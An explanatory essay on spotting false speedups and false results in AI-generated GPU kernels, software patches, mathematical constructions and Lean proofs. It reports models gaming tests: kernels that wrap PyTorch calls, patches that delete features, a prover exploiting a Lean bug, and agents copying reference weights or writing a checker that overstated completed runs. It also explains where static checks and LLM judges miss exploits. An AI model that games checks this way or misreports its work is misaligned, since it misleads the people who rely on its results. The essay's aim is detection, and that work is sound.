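### How KernelBench's tasks changed

METR published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* on 14 February 2025, six days before Sakana AI announced its hundredfold speedups. METR had re-evaluated KernelBench and removed tasks whose outputs were too small, too uniform or too independent of the input to test a kernel properly. Stanford Scaling Intelligence says METR removed 43 tasks, while METR reports removing 45 of 250.

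METR also discarded 17 solutions that used extra CUDA streams, because it couldn't time them reliably. It discarded another that was implausibly fast, believing that the kernel had read the reference's answer from reused memory. METR published its description of this exploit before Sakana AI made its claim, which the same exploit invalidated.

METR's agent, using o3-mini with 300 attempts per task, reached an average speedup of 1.81x on the remaining tasks and 14 new ones. METR warned that the reference implementations were naive PyTorch rather than highly optimized CUDA, which made the tasks easier than most professional kernel work.

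Stanford Scaling Intelligence later repaired the benchmark in version 0.1 by resizing the Level 1 and 2 tasks so that each takes 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100. Summing an array, for example, went from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds. A launch overhead of 10 microseconds would be about two thirds of the old time and 0.2% of the new one.

The group repaired most of the tasks that METR had flagged and replaced a task only when it saw no way to fix it. Some Level 2 tasks had always output 1 because they applied softmax after averaging over the whole array, so the group reordered the operations. Some Level 3 networks had kept an internal memory from one run to the next. They now take that memory as an input and return it as an output, which prevents information from leaking between runs. The group deliberately kept some unusual or redundant operations that also occur in real programs.

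Weak tasks still appear in later results. Poddar and colleagues' largest speedup, 88.63x, was on the same diagonal matrix task where Sakana AI had already obtained a 57x speedup over a wasteful baseline.

### Mean, geometric mean and median

Suppose a system speeds up 245 of 250 tasks by 1.2x and the other five by 100x. The arithmetic mean is

(5 × 100 + 245 × 1.2) / 250 ≈ 3.18x

The geometric mean multiplies all the speedups and takes the 250th root:

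(100^5 × 1.2^245)^(1/250) ≈ 1.31x

The median, the middle value when the speedups are in order, is 1.2x. If the five large speedups turn out to be false and the true figure for those tasks is 1x, the averages change as follows:

| Average | Five tasks at 100x | Same five tasks at 1x |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.18x | 1.20x |
| Geometric mean | 1.31x | 1.20x |
| Median | 1.20x | 1.20x |
| Speedup in total running time | 1.22x | 1.20x |

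The last row assumes that the baseline takes the same time on every task. Running all 250 tasks would then be only 1.22 times as fast, even if the five large speedups were real. A mean far above the median, such as CUDA-L1's mean of 3.12x and median of 1.42x, is a sign that a few tasks dominate the result.

The arithmetic mean also has a bias that doesn't depend on outliers. If a candidate is twice as fast as the baseline on one task and half as fast on another, its mean speedup is 1.25x. Swapping the candidate and the baseline gives 1.25x again, so each appears faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1x in both directions, which is why most kernel researchers prefer it.

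A geometric mean can still hide how uneven the gains are. Poddar and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 1.40x on Level 1, but the median is 1.01x because only 36 of the 100 tasks improved by more than 3%. The geometric mean for those 36 alone is 2.54x. A press release could accurately quote any of these three numbers.

An average also needs a rule for failed tasks. In *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for Google's TPU chips, one method produced a correct kernel for only one of five tasks, with a speedup of 1.42x. Averaging only the solved tasks would give 1.42x, but *JAXBench* counts each failure as 1x, which gives 1.07x. METR also replaced any result below 1x with 1x, reasoning that a user would keep the original code. That is sensible for someone who can test each kernel before adopting it, but such an average can never show a slowdown. Zhang and colleagues averaged only the solved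 tasks and kept the slowdowns. Their 0.88x for GPT-5.5 is therefore consistent with its kernels beating the TF32 baseline on 53% of tasks, and it isn't comparable with METR's 1.81x.

Anyone publishing a speedup over a set of tasks should report:

- the GPU, the software versions, and the precision of both programs
- running times in milliseconds for the candidate, eager PyTorch and the fastest compiled version
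- any CUDA graphs or other framework features that either program uses, and how long the first run takes
- how many tasks the system attempted, solved and made faster
- the median and the geometric mean over all tasks, with the value assigned to failures
- each speedup above about 10x separately, with its code
- the speedup of a complete program that uses the kernels, if the claim is about practical use

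## Comparing the result with the hardware limit and reading the code

The hardware limit is the shortest time in which a given processor could do a task's arithmetic and move its data. Because the processor's top speed is fixed, a measured time well below this limit points to a false gain, even if the baseline was slower than it needed to be. If the time is above the limit, the gain may be real or false, so someone still has to read the candidate's code.

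### Calculating the limit

A GPU can compute and transfer data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

minimum time = max(operations / peak rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The operations are additions and multiplications. The byte count assumes that the program reads each input from the GPU's main memory once, writes each output once, and keeps all intermediate results on the chip. Lin et al. and Hari et al. both use this formula, which engineers also call the speed-of-light bound.

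Take two BF16 matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, multiplied on an H100. Each number in the result is a sum of 4,096 products, which takes about 2 × 4,096 operations, and there are 4,096^2 such numbers:

2 × 4,096^3 ≈ 137.4 billion operations

Hari and colleagues give the H100's peak rate for 16-bit matrix arithmetic as 989.4 trillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The two inputs and the output hold 16.8 million numbers each, at two bytes per number, or about 101 million bytes in all. The two times are therefore

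arithmetic: 137.4 billion / 989.4 trillion per second ≈ 0.139 ms

memory: 101 million / 3.35 trillion per second ≈ 0.030 ms

and the limit is 0.139 milliseconds.

Now suppose that the baseline takes 0.2 milliseconds and someone reports a 100x speedup. The candidate would have to finish in 0.002 milliseconds, about 70 times faster than the limit allows. Moving the matrices alone would take 15 times that long. The largest speedup any program could achieve over this baseline is 0.2 / 0.139, or 1.44x.

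The peak rate needs some care. NVIDIA also publishes a rate twice as high, which applies only when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern. Both rates assume the chip's top clock speed of 1,980 MHz. Hari and colleagues worked out the limit for the same multiplication at 1,500 MHz, with the matrices stored as 32-bit numbers:

| Arithmetic | Storage | Clock | Arithmetic time | Memory time | Limit |
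|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1,980 MHz | 0.139 ms | 0.030 ms | 0.139 ms |
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 1,500 MHz | 0.183 ms | 0.060 ms | 0.183 ms |
| TF32 | 32-bit | 1,500 MHz | 0.367 ms | 0.060 ms | 0.367 ms |

At 1,500 MHz, a time of 0.25 milliseconds is impossible with TF32 but possible with 16-bit arithmetic. The limit used to call a result impossible should therefore be calculated with the fastest arithmetic and the highest clock speed that the candidate could have had.

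When a task involves little arithmetic, memory bandwidth limits its speed. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran the ReLU candidate with the reported 374x speedup on an H200, which moves 4.8 trillion bytes per second. The array held 1.6 billion 32-bit numbers, so reading it and writing the result takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a real 374x speedup, the baseline would have had to take at least a second. PyTorch needs about 7 milliseconds for this task on an H100, which has slower memory, so this calculation would have exposed the candidate without extra tests.

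The memory time assumes that the data start in main memory. If the harness doesn't clear the GPU's cache between runs, a small input may already be in the cache, and a legitimate candidate can beat the calculated limit.

### A detector based on the limit

Hari and colleagues built an automatic check that flags any candidate whose time is more than 10% below the limit, a margin that allows for measurement noise. Because they let candidates use 16-bit arithmetic on 32-bit data, the check uses the limit for that combination. For the matrix multiplication above, it would flag any time below about 0.165 milliseconds.

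The detector rarely flagged anything because most exploits didn't run faster than the hardware limit. Programs that ran exactly at the limit on all 59 problems would have a geometric mean speedup of 7.46x over PyTorch, so false gains can be large without exceeding it. One GPT-5.2 agent averaged 5.34x, still below 7.46x, before the candidates that failed review were removed and 2.85x afterwards. Exploits accounted for most of the difference.

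A candidate that skips part of the work can easily have a runtime above the hardware minimum. Suppose the baseline takes 1 millisecond, the minimum is 0.1 milliseconds, and a kernel that does all the work takes 0.8 milliseconds. A candidate that does only half the work might take 0.4 milliseconds, which is a 2.5x speedup over the baseline but still four times the minimum.

The detector can also flag a legitimate candidate. Lin and colleagues calculate limits with a tool called SOLAR, which traces the PyTorch reference and counts its operations and memory transfers. SOLAR uses the arrays' shapes but not their values. Suppose a reference multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix by a full one. A count based on shapes gives 137.4 billion operations and a limit of 0.183 milliseconds, as in the second row of the table. But the task only requires multiplying each row of the full matrix by one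 number. Reading that matrix and writing the result takes about 0.040 milliseconds, so a correct kernel could run more than four times faster than the calculated limit. When a candidate's time falls below the limit, Lin and colleagues therefore check both the candidate and the limit.

They also use the limit to replace speedup as the benchmark's score. If T_b is the baseline's time, T_k the candidate's and T_min the limit, the score is

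score = (T_b - T_min) / ((T_k - T_min) + (T_b - T_min))

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a candidate that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Speedup doesn't measure how close a kernel is to the limit. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with its distance from the limit, and some kernels that were 10 times faster than PyTorch were still more than 10 times slower than the hardware allowed. No possible time scores above 1, so a few extreme results can't dominate an average. A false gain can still raise the score if the reported time stays above the limit. For example, a candidate that skips some of the work and finishes in 60 microseconds scores 0.83.

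### Reading the code by hand and with static checks

A person checking a kernel should start at the line that writes the output and trace each value back to the inputs. Reading from the top can mislead, as with the unused convolution loops in Sakana AI's 124x kernel. They should also check which inputs reach each branch. The 374x ReLU candidate included a working ReLU kernel, but inputs of the tested shape never reached it.

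Static checks examine code without running it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes one used while training GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language based on Python. The check finds every custom kernel in the code, then starts from the class that the harness calls and follows every function named there, every function named in those functions, and so on. If this search never reaches a custom kernel, the candidate earns no reward.

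Tehrani and colleagues observed six kinds of exploit. The last column of the table follows from how the check works:

| Exploit | What the candidate does | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own operation | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it | Yes, unless it calls another one |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch, then copies the result with a custom kernel | No |
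| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | No |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores the result | No |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | No |

These exploits mostly fake the use of a custom kernel. The output can be right and the timing accurate, but PyTorch has done the real work, so the candidate is typically no faster than PyTorch. The reward formula may explain why the model produced them anyway. A candidate that fails to compile or gives wrong output earns 0. A correct one earns

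reward = 1 / (1 + e^-(1 + speedup - 1.8))

where the speedup is relative to compiled PyTorch. A candidate that merely matches compiled PyTorch earns about 0.55 out of a possible 1. Wrapping a PyTorch call in a pointless kernel was therefore a safe way to get over half of the maximum reward, while a real attempt risked getting nothing.

Hari and colleagues use a profiler to list the kernels the GPU runs, and flag the candidate if every kernel listed belongs to PyTorch or one of NVIDIA's libraries. This also catches ghost optimizations, because the custom kernel never appears on the list, but it misses identity kernels, because the profiler lists their pointless copy as a custom kernel.

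### LLM judges

An LLM judge can detect a pointless copy or a missing step that simple rules miss. Tehrani and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge candidates that passed the static check. The judge's prompt listed the known exploits and included a label for new ones.

Hari and colleagues also gave their judge the calculation of the hardware limit, which describes how much arithmetic and data movement the task should need. The judge found kernels that returned a stored constant, omitted a step such as adding a bias, or computed only part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. Others replaced a complicated function with a straight line fitted to the benchmark's inputs. Once an agent had used an exploit, its later attempts tended to reuse it, so a reviewer who finds one exploit should also check the attempts that built on it.

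The best evidence on how far to trust such judges comes from Zhang and colleagues. They collected the 453 kernels that had passed their hidden tests and were still faster than the TF32 baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which had also written some of the kernels, each read all of them, along with the reference code and the measured results:

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
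| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the six by hand, cleared two and classed the other four, or 0.9% of the total, as real exploits.

The two judges often disagreed. Claude flagged 14 kernels and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but only six were the same. That is more than the one or so expected if they had flagged kernels at random, but either judge alone would have given a very different list. They differed partly because GPT-5.5 often objected to unusual inputs, such as arrays containing NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation).

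Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but can discard real problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebraic simplifications whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. If so, 12 kernels are wrong rather than 4. The 405 kernels that neither judge flagged may include more.

The four kernels that Zhang and colleagues classed as exploits show how subtle the remaining cases are:

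- Kimi K2.6's loss function with the mixed-up labels, which scored 8.3x, still read every number in the array, so comparing it with the hardware limit wouldn't reveal the mistake.
- Gemini 3 Flash replaced a normalization with a constant, for a speedup of 1.1x. The reference scales 32 groups of numbers to length 1, joins them and divides by the total length. That length is √32 unless a group consists entirely of zeros, so the kernel always divided by √32.
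- Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros where the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps, the starting point hardly affects the output. The speedup was only 1.02x.
- GPT-5.5 wrote a cumulative product, in which each output is the product of all the inputs up to that point. The kernel stopped as soon as the product reached zero, for a speedup of 4.3x.

The last one probably isn't an exploit in the usual sense. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent after about 150 of the row's 32,768 numbers, and the computer rounds it to zero. Every later product is then zero, so the kernel can stop early because it has already filled the output with zeros. Claude was mistaken in objecting that inputs of 1 or more would give wrong results, because the kernel stops only if the product is exactly zero. GPT-5.5 correctly objected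 that zero times infinity or NaN gives NaN, but that is a narrow case. The kernel is right for ordinary numbers, but its speedup depends on the data. On inputs close to 1 it would have to process the whole row, and the 4.3x speedup might disappear.

A judge's objection is most useful when it suggests a test. Someone could check Gemini's shortcut by running it on an input that leaves one group empty. Zhang and colleagues propose automating this with a language model that looks for hidden assumptions in each kernel and generates inputs that violate them.

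### When is a shortcut legitimate?

People who disagree about a shortcut are often asking different questions. Some ask whether the program gives the right answer on its intended inputs, and others ask whether its speedup supports the claim made about it. Hari and colleagues were studying custom kernels, so they excluded working programs that only called PyTorch, though a user who just wants a faster program would have reason to keep them. Including these programs would have raised one GPT-5-mini agent's average speedup from 1.27x to 2.28x.

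Li, Wang and colleagues report a 64x speedup for a CUDA-L1 kernel that multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one. Like Sakana AI's kernel for the same task, it multiplies each row of the full matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry and skips the unnecessary multiplications by zero. For example, if the diagonal is 2 and 5, and the full matrix has rows (1, 3) and (4, 6), the result has rows (2, 6) and (20, 30).

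The kernel is legitimate by the best general criterion, which is that it returns a correct result for every valid input. The objection is that its 64x speedup mostly reflects how wasteful the reference was. It would be fair to keep the kernel but compare it with a PyTorch program that also scales the rows, which would probably bring the speedup close to 1x.

CUDA-L1's largest speedup on the A100 was 120x, on a Level 2 task. The task's output may always be zero, which would let the kernel return that constant and skip the work. Li, Wang and colleagues neither name the task nor describe the kernel, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

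GPT-5.5 achieved such speedups on the three always-zero tasks that Zhang and colleagues excluded. One is the task that removes all positive numbers and then all negative ones. Another reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the row's average, which gives zero because the row has only one number left. The third normalizes groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, then takes the average of everything.

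Zhang and colleagues write that all three outputs are zero regardless of the network's weights, but this seems wrong for the third. PyTorch's group normalization normally includes adjustable scales, which start at one, and shifts, which start at zero. Once training changes them, the average is generally no longer zero. A kernel that always returns zero would pass every test on the untrained network but fail on a trained one.

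For the other two tasks, returning zero is correct for every input, so the criterion that allows the diagonal kernel also allows this. The objection is that nobody needs a faster way to produce zeros, and the speedup doesn't measure performance on the convolution or matrix multiplication that the task appears to test. Hari and colleagues concede that returning zero could count as a valid optimization, but they dropped the row task because they wanted a different implementation.

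Requiring the candidate to carry out the steps in the reference would also forbid the diagonal kernel, along with many of the best optimizations. Zhang and colleagues instead judged tasks by whether the output depends on the input. They kept three other tasks on which simplification gave speedups above 10x, including one that takes the same average twice in a row. Their criterion is easy to apply, but a task in which almost all the computation is redundant is hardly a better test than one in which all of it is. In both cases, repairing or removing the task makes more sense than treating the simplification as cheating.

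GPT-5.5 wrote both of the kernels that Zhang and colleagues cleared by hand, and each had sizes fixed to fit one shape. One handles exactly 64 channels. The other is part of an image-recognition network and sums 128 products for each output. The benchmark sets the network's width to 128, but the reference code defaults to 512. At that width, the kernel would sum only a quarter of the products and return wrong numbers without warning.

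Both judges called these kernels hacks because they were prompted to consider whether the code worked beyond the tested shapes. Zhang and colleagues agreed with the judges about what the code did but applied a looser criterion, under which a kernel has to be correct only for the inputs that the task specifies.

The objection to the looser criterion is that code often stays in use after its specification is gone, and someone who copies the kernel into another program may not know about the restriction. A specialized kernel should therefore check the shape and either stop with an error or switch to general code. This check alone doesn't make a kernel legitimate, since the 374x ReLU candidate also had one.

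A kernel that lowers precision by using 16-bit arithmetic for a 32-bit task usually gives slightly different numbers, so it fails a test for exact equality. Most kernels that add numbers in a different order also fail that test. The tight tolerance that Lin and colleagues require is meant to keep the error small enough for the intended use.

A benchmark's tolerance may not suit a particular user, and the gain may come from the number format rather than from better code. In the matrix example, switching from TF32 to 16-bit arithmetic halves the hardware limit from 0.367 to 0.183 milliseconds, so the format alone could account for a speedup of up to 2x. For a task like ReLU, where moving the data takes nearly all the time, 16-bit arithmetic saves almost no time if the data stay in 32-bit form. A user considering the faster version should measure its effect on the final result, such as a network's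 accuracy on real data.

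## False gains in program repair, mathematics and software optimization

As with GPU kernels, people use code to score mathematical constructions, formal proofs and patches for large programs, and false gains occur in all of these fields.

### Software patches

Program repair systems search for changes that make a faulty program pass its tests. GenProg, an early system, used evolutionary search. In 2015, Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and related systems. They found that flawed validation scripts had accepted many of them, and that most of the accepted patches amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting a feature can make the tests pass because the failure disappears with it, as long as no other test needs the feature.

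Language models sometimes exploit gaps in tests when asked to make software faster. GSO, a benchmark built from real codebases, counts a patch as a success if the code still passes its correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. One task concerned Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. Whenever a program created a certain kind of data model, Pydantic searched the whole list of running functions to find which file the call came from. A legitimate fix looks up the one relevant entry directly. A Gemini model instead deleted the step that needed the information. Creating these data models became almost instant, but Python could no longer save them to disk, which the tests didn't check.

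Three other patches exploited different gaps:

| Task and model | What the patch did | Gap in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A NumPy array function, o3 | Made Python load another copy of NumPy and inserted a new function into it | They didn't check which copy they were timing |
| NumPy's exponential function, GPT-5 | Looked up 16-bit answers in a precomputed table | They rewarded a speedup limited to one number format |
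| Selecting rows from a dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Checked three row numbers to decide whether the whole list was consecutive | They had no list that was consecutive only at those three places |

The third patch can return the wrong rows. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, the program returns rows 0 to 4 because the first, middle and last numbers match those of a consecutive list. The tests were unlikely to catch this error because they used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never has this pattern.

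The lookup table is more debatable. It can hold the right answer for every 16-bit number, since there are only 65,536 of them. But the expert had made the built-in function itself faster, while GPT-5's patch sped up only 16-bit calls with default settings and sent every other call through an extra layer of Python.

GSO's developers looked for such patches with an LLM judge. They gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a set of criteria, asked for several independent verdicts, and took the majority. Their confidence score is the share of verdicts that agree with the majority, so four out of five gives 0.8. If GPT-5 misjudges a patch the same way every time, the confidence is 1 even though the verdict is wrong. The developers also checked hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which helps find false alarms but doesn't show how many hacks the judge missed.

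On average, the judge classed about 30% of the models' attempts as reward hacks. The correctness tests stopped only about two fifths of these hacks, and those that passed made up 18% of attempts. Crude shortcuts seldom matched the expert's speedup, so the speed requirement stopped most of the remaining hacks, leaving between 1% and 5%.

The 30% is therefore how often models produced a hack, and the 1% to 5% is how often a hack counted as a success. Even the smaller figure can matter on a hard benchmark. If a model scores 10% and 3% of its attempts are successful hacks, nearly a third of its score is false. When the developers removed the hacks, o3 fell from second to sixth place.

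### Mathematical constructions

In mathematics, an optimizer often searches for an object with a good numerical property, such as a dense packing of circles. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems, mostly of this kind. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

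A mathematical construction is easier to verify than a speedup, because anyone with the coordinates can check it without rerunning the search or using the same hardware. But the check has to be strict enough to catch errors as small as the claimed improvement. Ishibashi and colleagues recorded a sum of radii above 10^10 for 26 circles in a unit square, which was obviously wrong. The sums for competing packings can differ only in the fifth decimal place, and a false gain that small is much harder to spot.

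Suppose that a harness allows for rounding by accepting overlaps of up to 0.000001, both between two circles and between a circle and the edge of the square. Starting from any valid packing, a candidate can enlarge every radius by half that amount and still pass. The sum of the 26 radii then rises by

26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013

without any better arrangement. The harness could report this as a new record.

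Exact arithmetic removes the problem. Two circles with centers (x_1, y_1) and (x_2, y_2) and radii r_1 and r_2 don't overlap if

(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (y_1 - y_2)^2 ≥ (r_1 + r_2)^2

If the coordinates and radii are fractions, a computer can check the packing without rounding. The search can still use fast, rounded arithmetic. Before the final check, the user reduces every radius by the full tolerance, which removes any overlap the harness allowed and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026. If the packing still beats the record, the improvement is real.

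The harness should also calculate the score itself. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve's program proposes only the centers and the harness computes the radius, so a candidate cannot supply an inflated radius.

A correct score on a finite set of cases doesn't prove a general theorem. A program that constructs a good object for every size up to 20 may still fail at 21. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* therefore treats AlphaEvolve's results as conjectures or proof sketches, and leaves the general argument to mathematicians.

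### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 correction

A formal proof can cover every case. In Lean, a user writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) checks every step. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek counted as valid some proofs that had never reached Lean's kernel.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) described two language models that write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that passed verification and 0 for any other. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. The smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had not, bringing the total to 62.

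Ren and colleagues attributed this to a new skill, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". The smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns the size of a set into an ordinary whole number, and the larger model did not.

The scores were a warning sign. With 1,024 attempts per problem and no written reasoning before the proof, the smaller model solved 23 problems and the larger one only 16. The smaller model solved just 11 when it reasoned first, which normally helps. Excluding the 13 surprising successes lowers its score without reasoning from 23 to 10, much closer to what one would expect.

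Lean users found the fault within a day of discussing the result in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a chat thread that Jiang started in 2025. Wang Jingting pointed out that both example proofs in the paper's appendix relied on a command called `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing. Jason Rute added that one of them ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Another checking tool then classified the first proof as incomplete.

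The command is meant for people. It searches Lean's library for results that might help with the current step and prints suggestions. If none of them completes the step, it fills the gap with `sorry`, a placeholder that lets the user continue and finish the proof later. Lean normally warns when a theorem contains this placeholder.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why the warning was missing:

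1. `apply?` inserted a type of placeholder that Lean reserves for use after an error, but it didn't report an error.
2. The proof also contained a type whose "universe level" Lean couldn't determine. (Lean sorts types into such levels to avoid logical paradoxes.) `Cardinal.toNat` can cause this, and it is a real error.
3. Lean hid the error message because it contained the placeholder. Its rule is that an earlier message should already have covered the problem.
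4. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem. The proof never reached the core checker, and Lean never got to the stage at which it warns about placeholders.

The user saw no error or warning, but Lean had not added any theorem to its list of proved results. Zhu used the same trick to write a three-line "proof" of a false statement. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, then showed that any later proof that tried to use this statement failed, because Lean had no record of it. The core checker had not accepted anything false, so the episode gives no reason to doubt proofs that it did check.

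DeepSeek's harness appears to have treated the absence of error messages as success. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that it judged proofs by Lean's messages and that the new one should work the same way. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the usual checks and found that some of them would have missed the fault too:

| Check | Result for the false proofs |
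|---|---|
| Build the whole project | Passes, because Lean prints no error |
| Run the saved theorems through the core checker again | Passes, because Lean saved no theorem |
| List the axioms that the theorem depends on | Fails, because the theorem doesn't exist |
| Compare the submission with the required theorem | Fails, because the theorem is missing |

DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9.0. A change in version 4.13.0 had already blocked this exploit, but Zhu found a related one that still worked in the latest version at the time, and the developers blocked it in 4.20.0.

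Most of DeepSeek's results held up when rechecked. Volunteers examined the 439 proofs that the company had published for miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and found one that relied on the flaw. That problem wasn't in the test set, so the headline score of 88.9% didn't change. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran the larger model's 49 proofs through a strict checker, and all passed. Tsoukalas also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found two with mistakes that made them much easier. With those statements corrected, the score was 47 of 657, still far above the previous record.

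Early criticism had gone further. InfoQ (2025) quotes Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, warning that the PutnamBench proofs might be "nonsense". The warning was correct for the examples in the appendix but not for the 49 proofs behind the main claim.

DeepSeek later revised its paper. According to Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledged in the new version that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and repeated that the larger model's outputs don't show this behavior. However, one reader noticed that the revision also lowers the larger model's score in one miniF2F category from 18 to 17. The false miniF2F proof had also disappeared from the published files, so the larger model had probably written it.

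It isn't clear how the smaller model came to use the flaw so often. The simplest explanation is that it came across the combination of `apply?` and `Cardinal.toNat` during training and received a reward for using it.

The Lean version matters because a more recent bug let some versions accept invalid proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, whereas Anthropic's formalization has 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in 4.34.0.

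Rechecking an important proof in a corrected version of Lean is a sensible precaution, but a proof that fails there isn't necessarily wrong. When a volunteer moved DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs from Lean 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, 73 stopped working, mostly because theorems in Lean's library had new names.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

As with GPU kernels, a proof covers only its formal statement, which may not match the original problem. The two faulty PutnamBench problems had this flaw and did not involve a bug in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) searched five sets of Lean problems for such mismatches.

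One of their examples concerns an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and every sequence has period zero, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. DeepSeek's revised paper uses this problem as an example of its model exploiting a faulty statement. The benchmark's developers have since corrected it.

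The same thing can happen with research problems. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its proof was valid, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, so Aristotle had solved an easier problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that nobody noticed the mistake in the statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

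Some mistakes make a problem impossible instead. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, so 1 - 4 gives 0. One benchmark problem asks for a proof that every number of the form a^2 + 1 can also be written as b^2 - 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because b = a + 2 always works. For a = 1, the first expression gives 2, and b = 3 gives

9 - 12 + 5 = 2

In Lean's natural numbers, however, 9 - 12 is 0, so the result is 5. No other b gives 2 either, which makes the formal statement false.

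Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five problem sets, which contained 10,318 problems, and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them for defects that a computer could prove, such as contradictory assumptions. These figures aren't error rates, because many problems appear in more than one version and many warnings are harmless. In ProverBench, DeepSeek's own problem set, 199 of the warnings were for unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so if the file declares the desired conclusion as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it.

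Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how defects in problem statements affect scores by correcting 20 problems that were unprovable as originally stated. DeepSeek's smaller model solved none of them before the correction and three afterwards, while a second prover went from none to two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

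## When an AI agent runs the experiment and reports the result

An AI agent given a whole research task has much more control over its score than the optimizer in a plain search loop. It spends hours running its own experiments, then writes a report. It may be able to edit the scoring script, open files that contain the answers, choose which runs to report and word the conclusion. Any of these can create a false gain, even if the original harness had no flaw.

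### The scoring script

An agent that can write to the folder containing the scoring script can change the script, deliberately or while fixing something else. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the original code produced the final score. The simplest evidence is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so matching hashes from before and after the run show that the script is the same.

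An unchanged script can still return a wrong number, because it depends on libraries, data and settings that the agent may have changed. The kernels that replaced PyTorch's timing functions, for example, did not have to edit the script. It is therefore better for someone else to copy only the agent's submission, such as a source file or a trained model, to a clean machine and score it there with the original code.

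Often the agent wrote the scoring code itself, so there is no original version to check it against. A reviewer can instead run the code on submissions whose correct results are known. Comparing the baseline with itself should show no gain, and a deliberately broken method should fail.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty check that an agent wrote for its own work. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it, although four planned experiments had never started. A check cannot find a missing experiment if its own list also omits that experiment. A reviewer should compare the logs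 with a plan dated before the first run.

### Answers within the agent's reach

One task in RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, asks an agent to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data). The harness times the script and compares the resulting weights with those from the original script. The sum of the absolute differences across all weights must be below 5.3. An agent can pass by copying the reference weights and skipping the training, in which case the harness accurately records a very short time and a perfect match.

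In June 2025 METR reported that frontier models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment in RE-Bench. On the fine-tuning task, the rate of exploitation was close to 100%. As with the answers left in GPU memory, a candidate's match with the reference is weak evidence that it did the work if it can read the reference. Rerunning the agent's script with different training data would expose copying of the stored weights, because those weights would no longer be the right answer.

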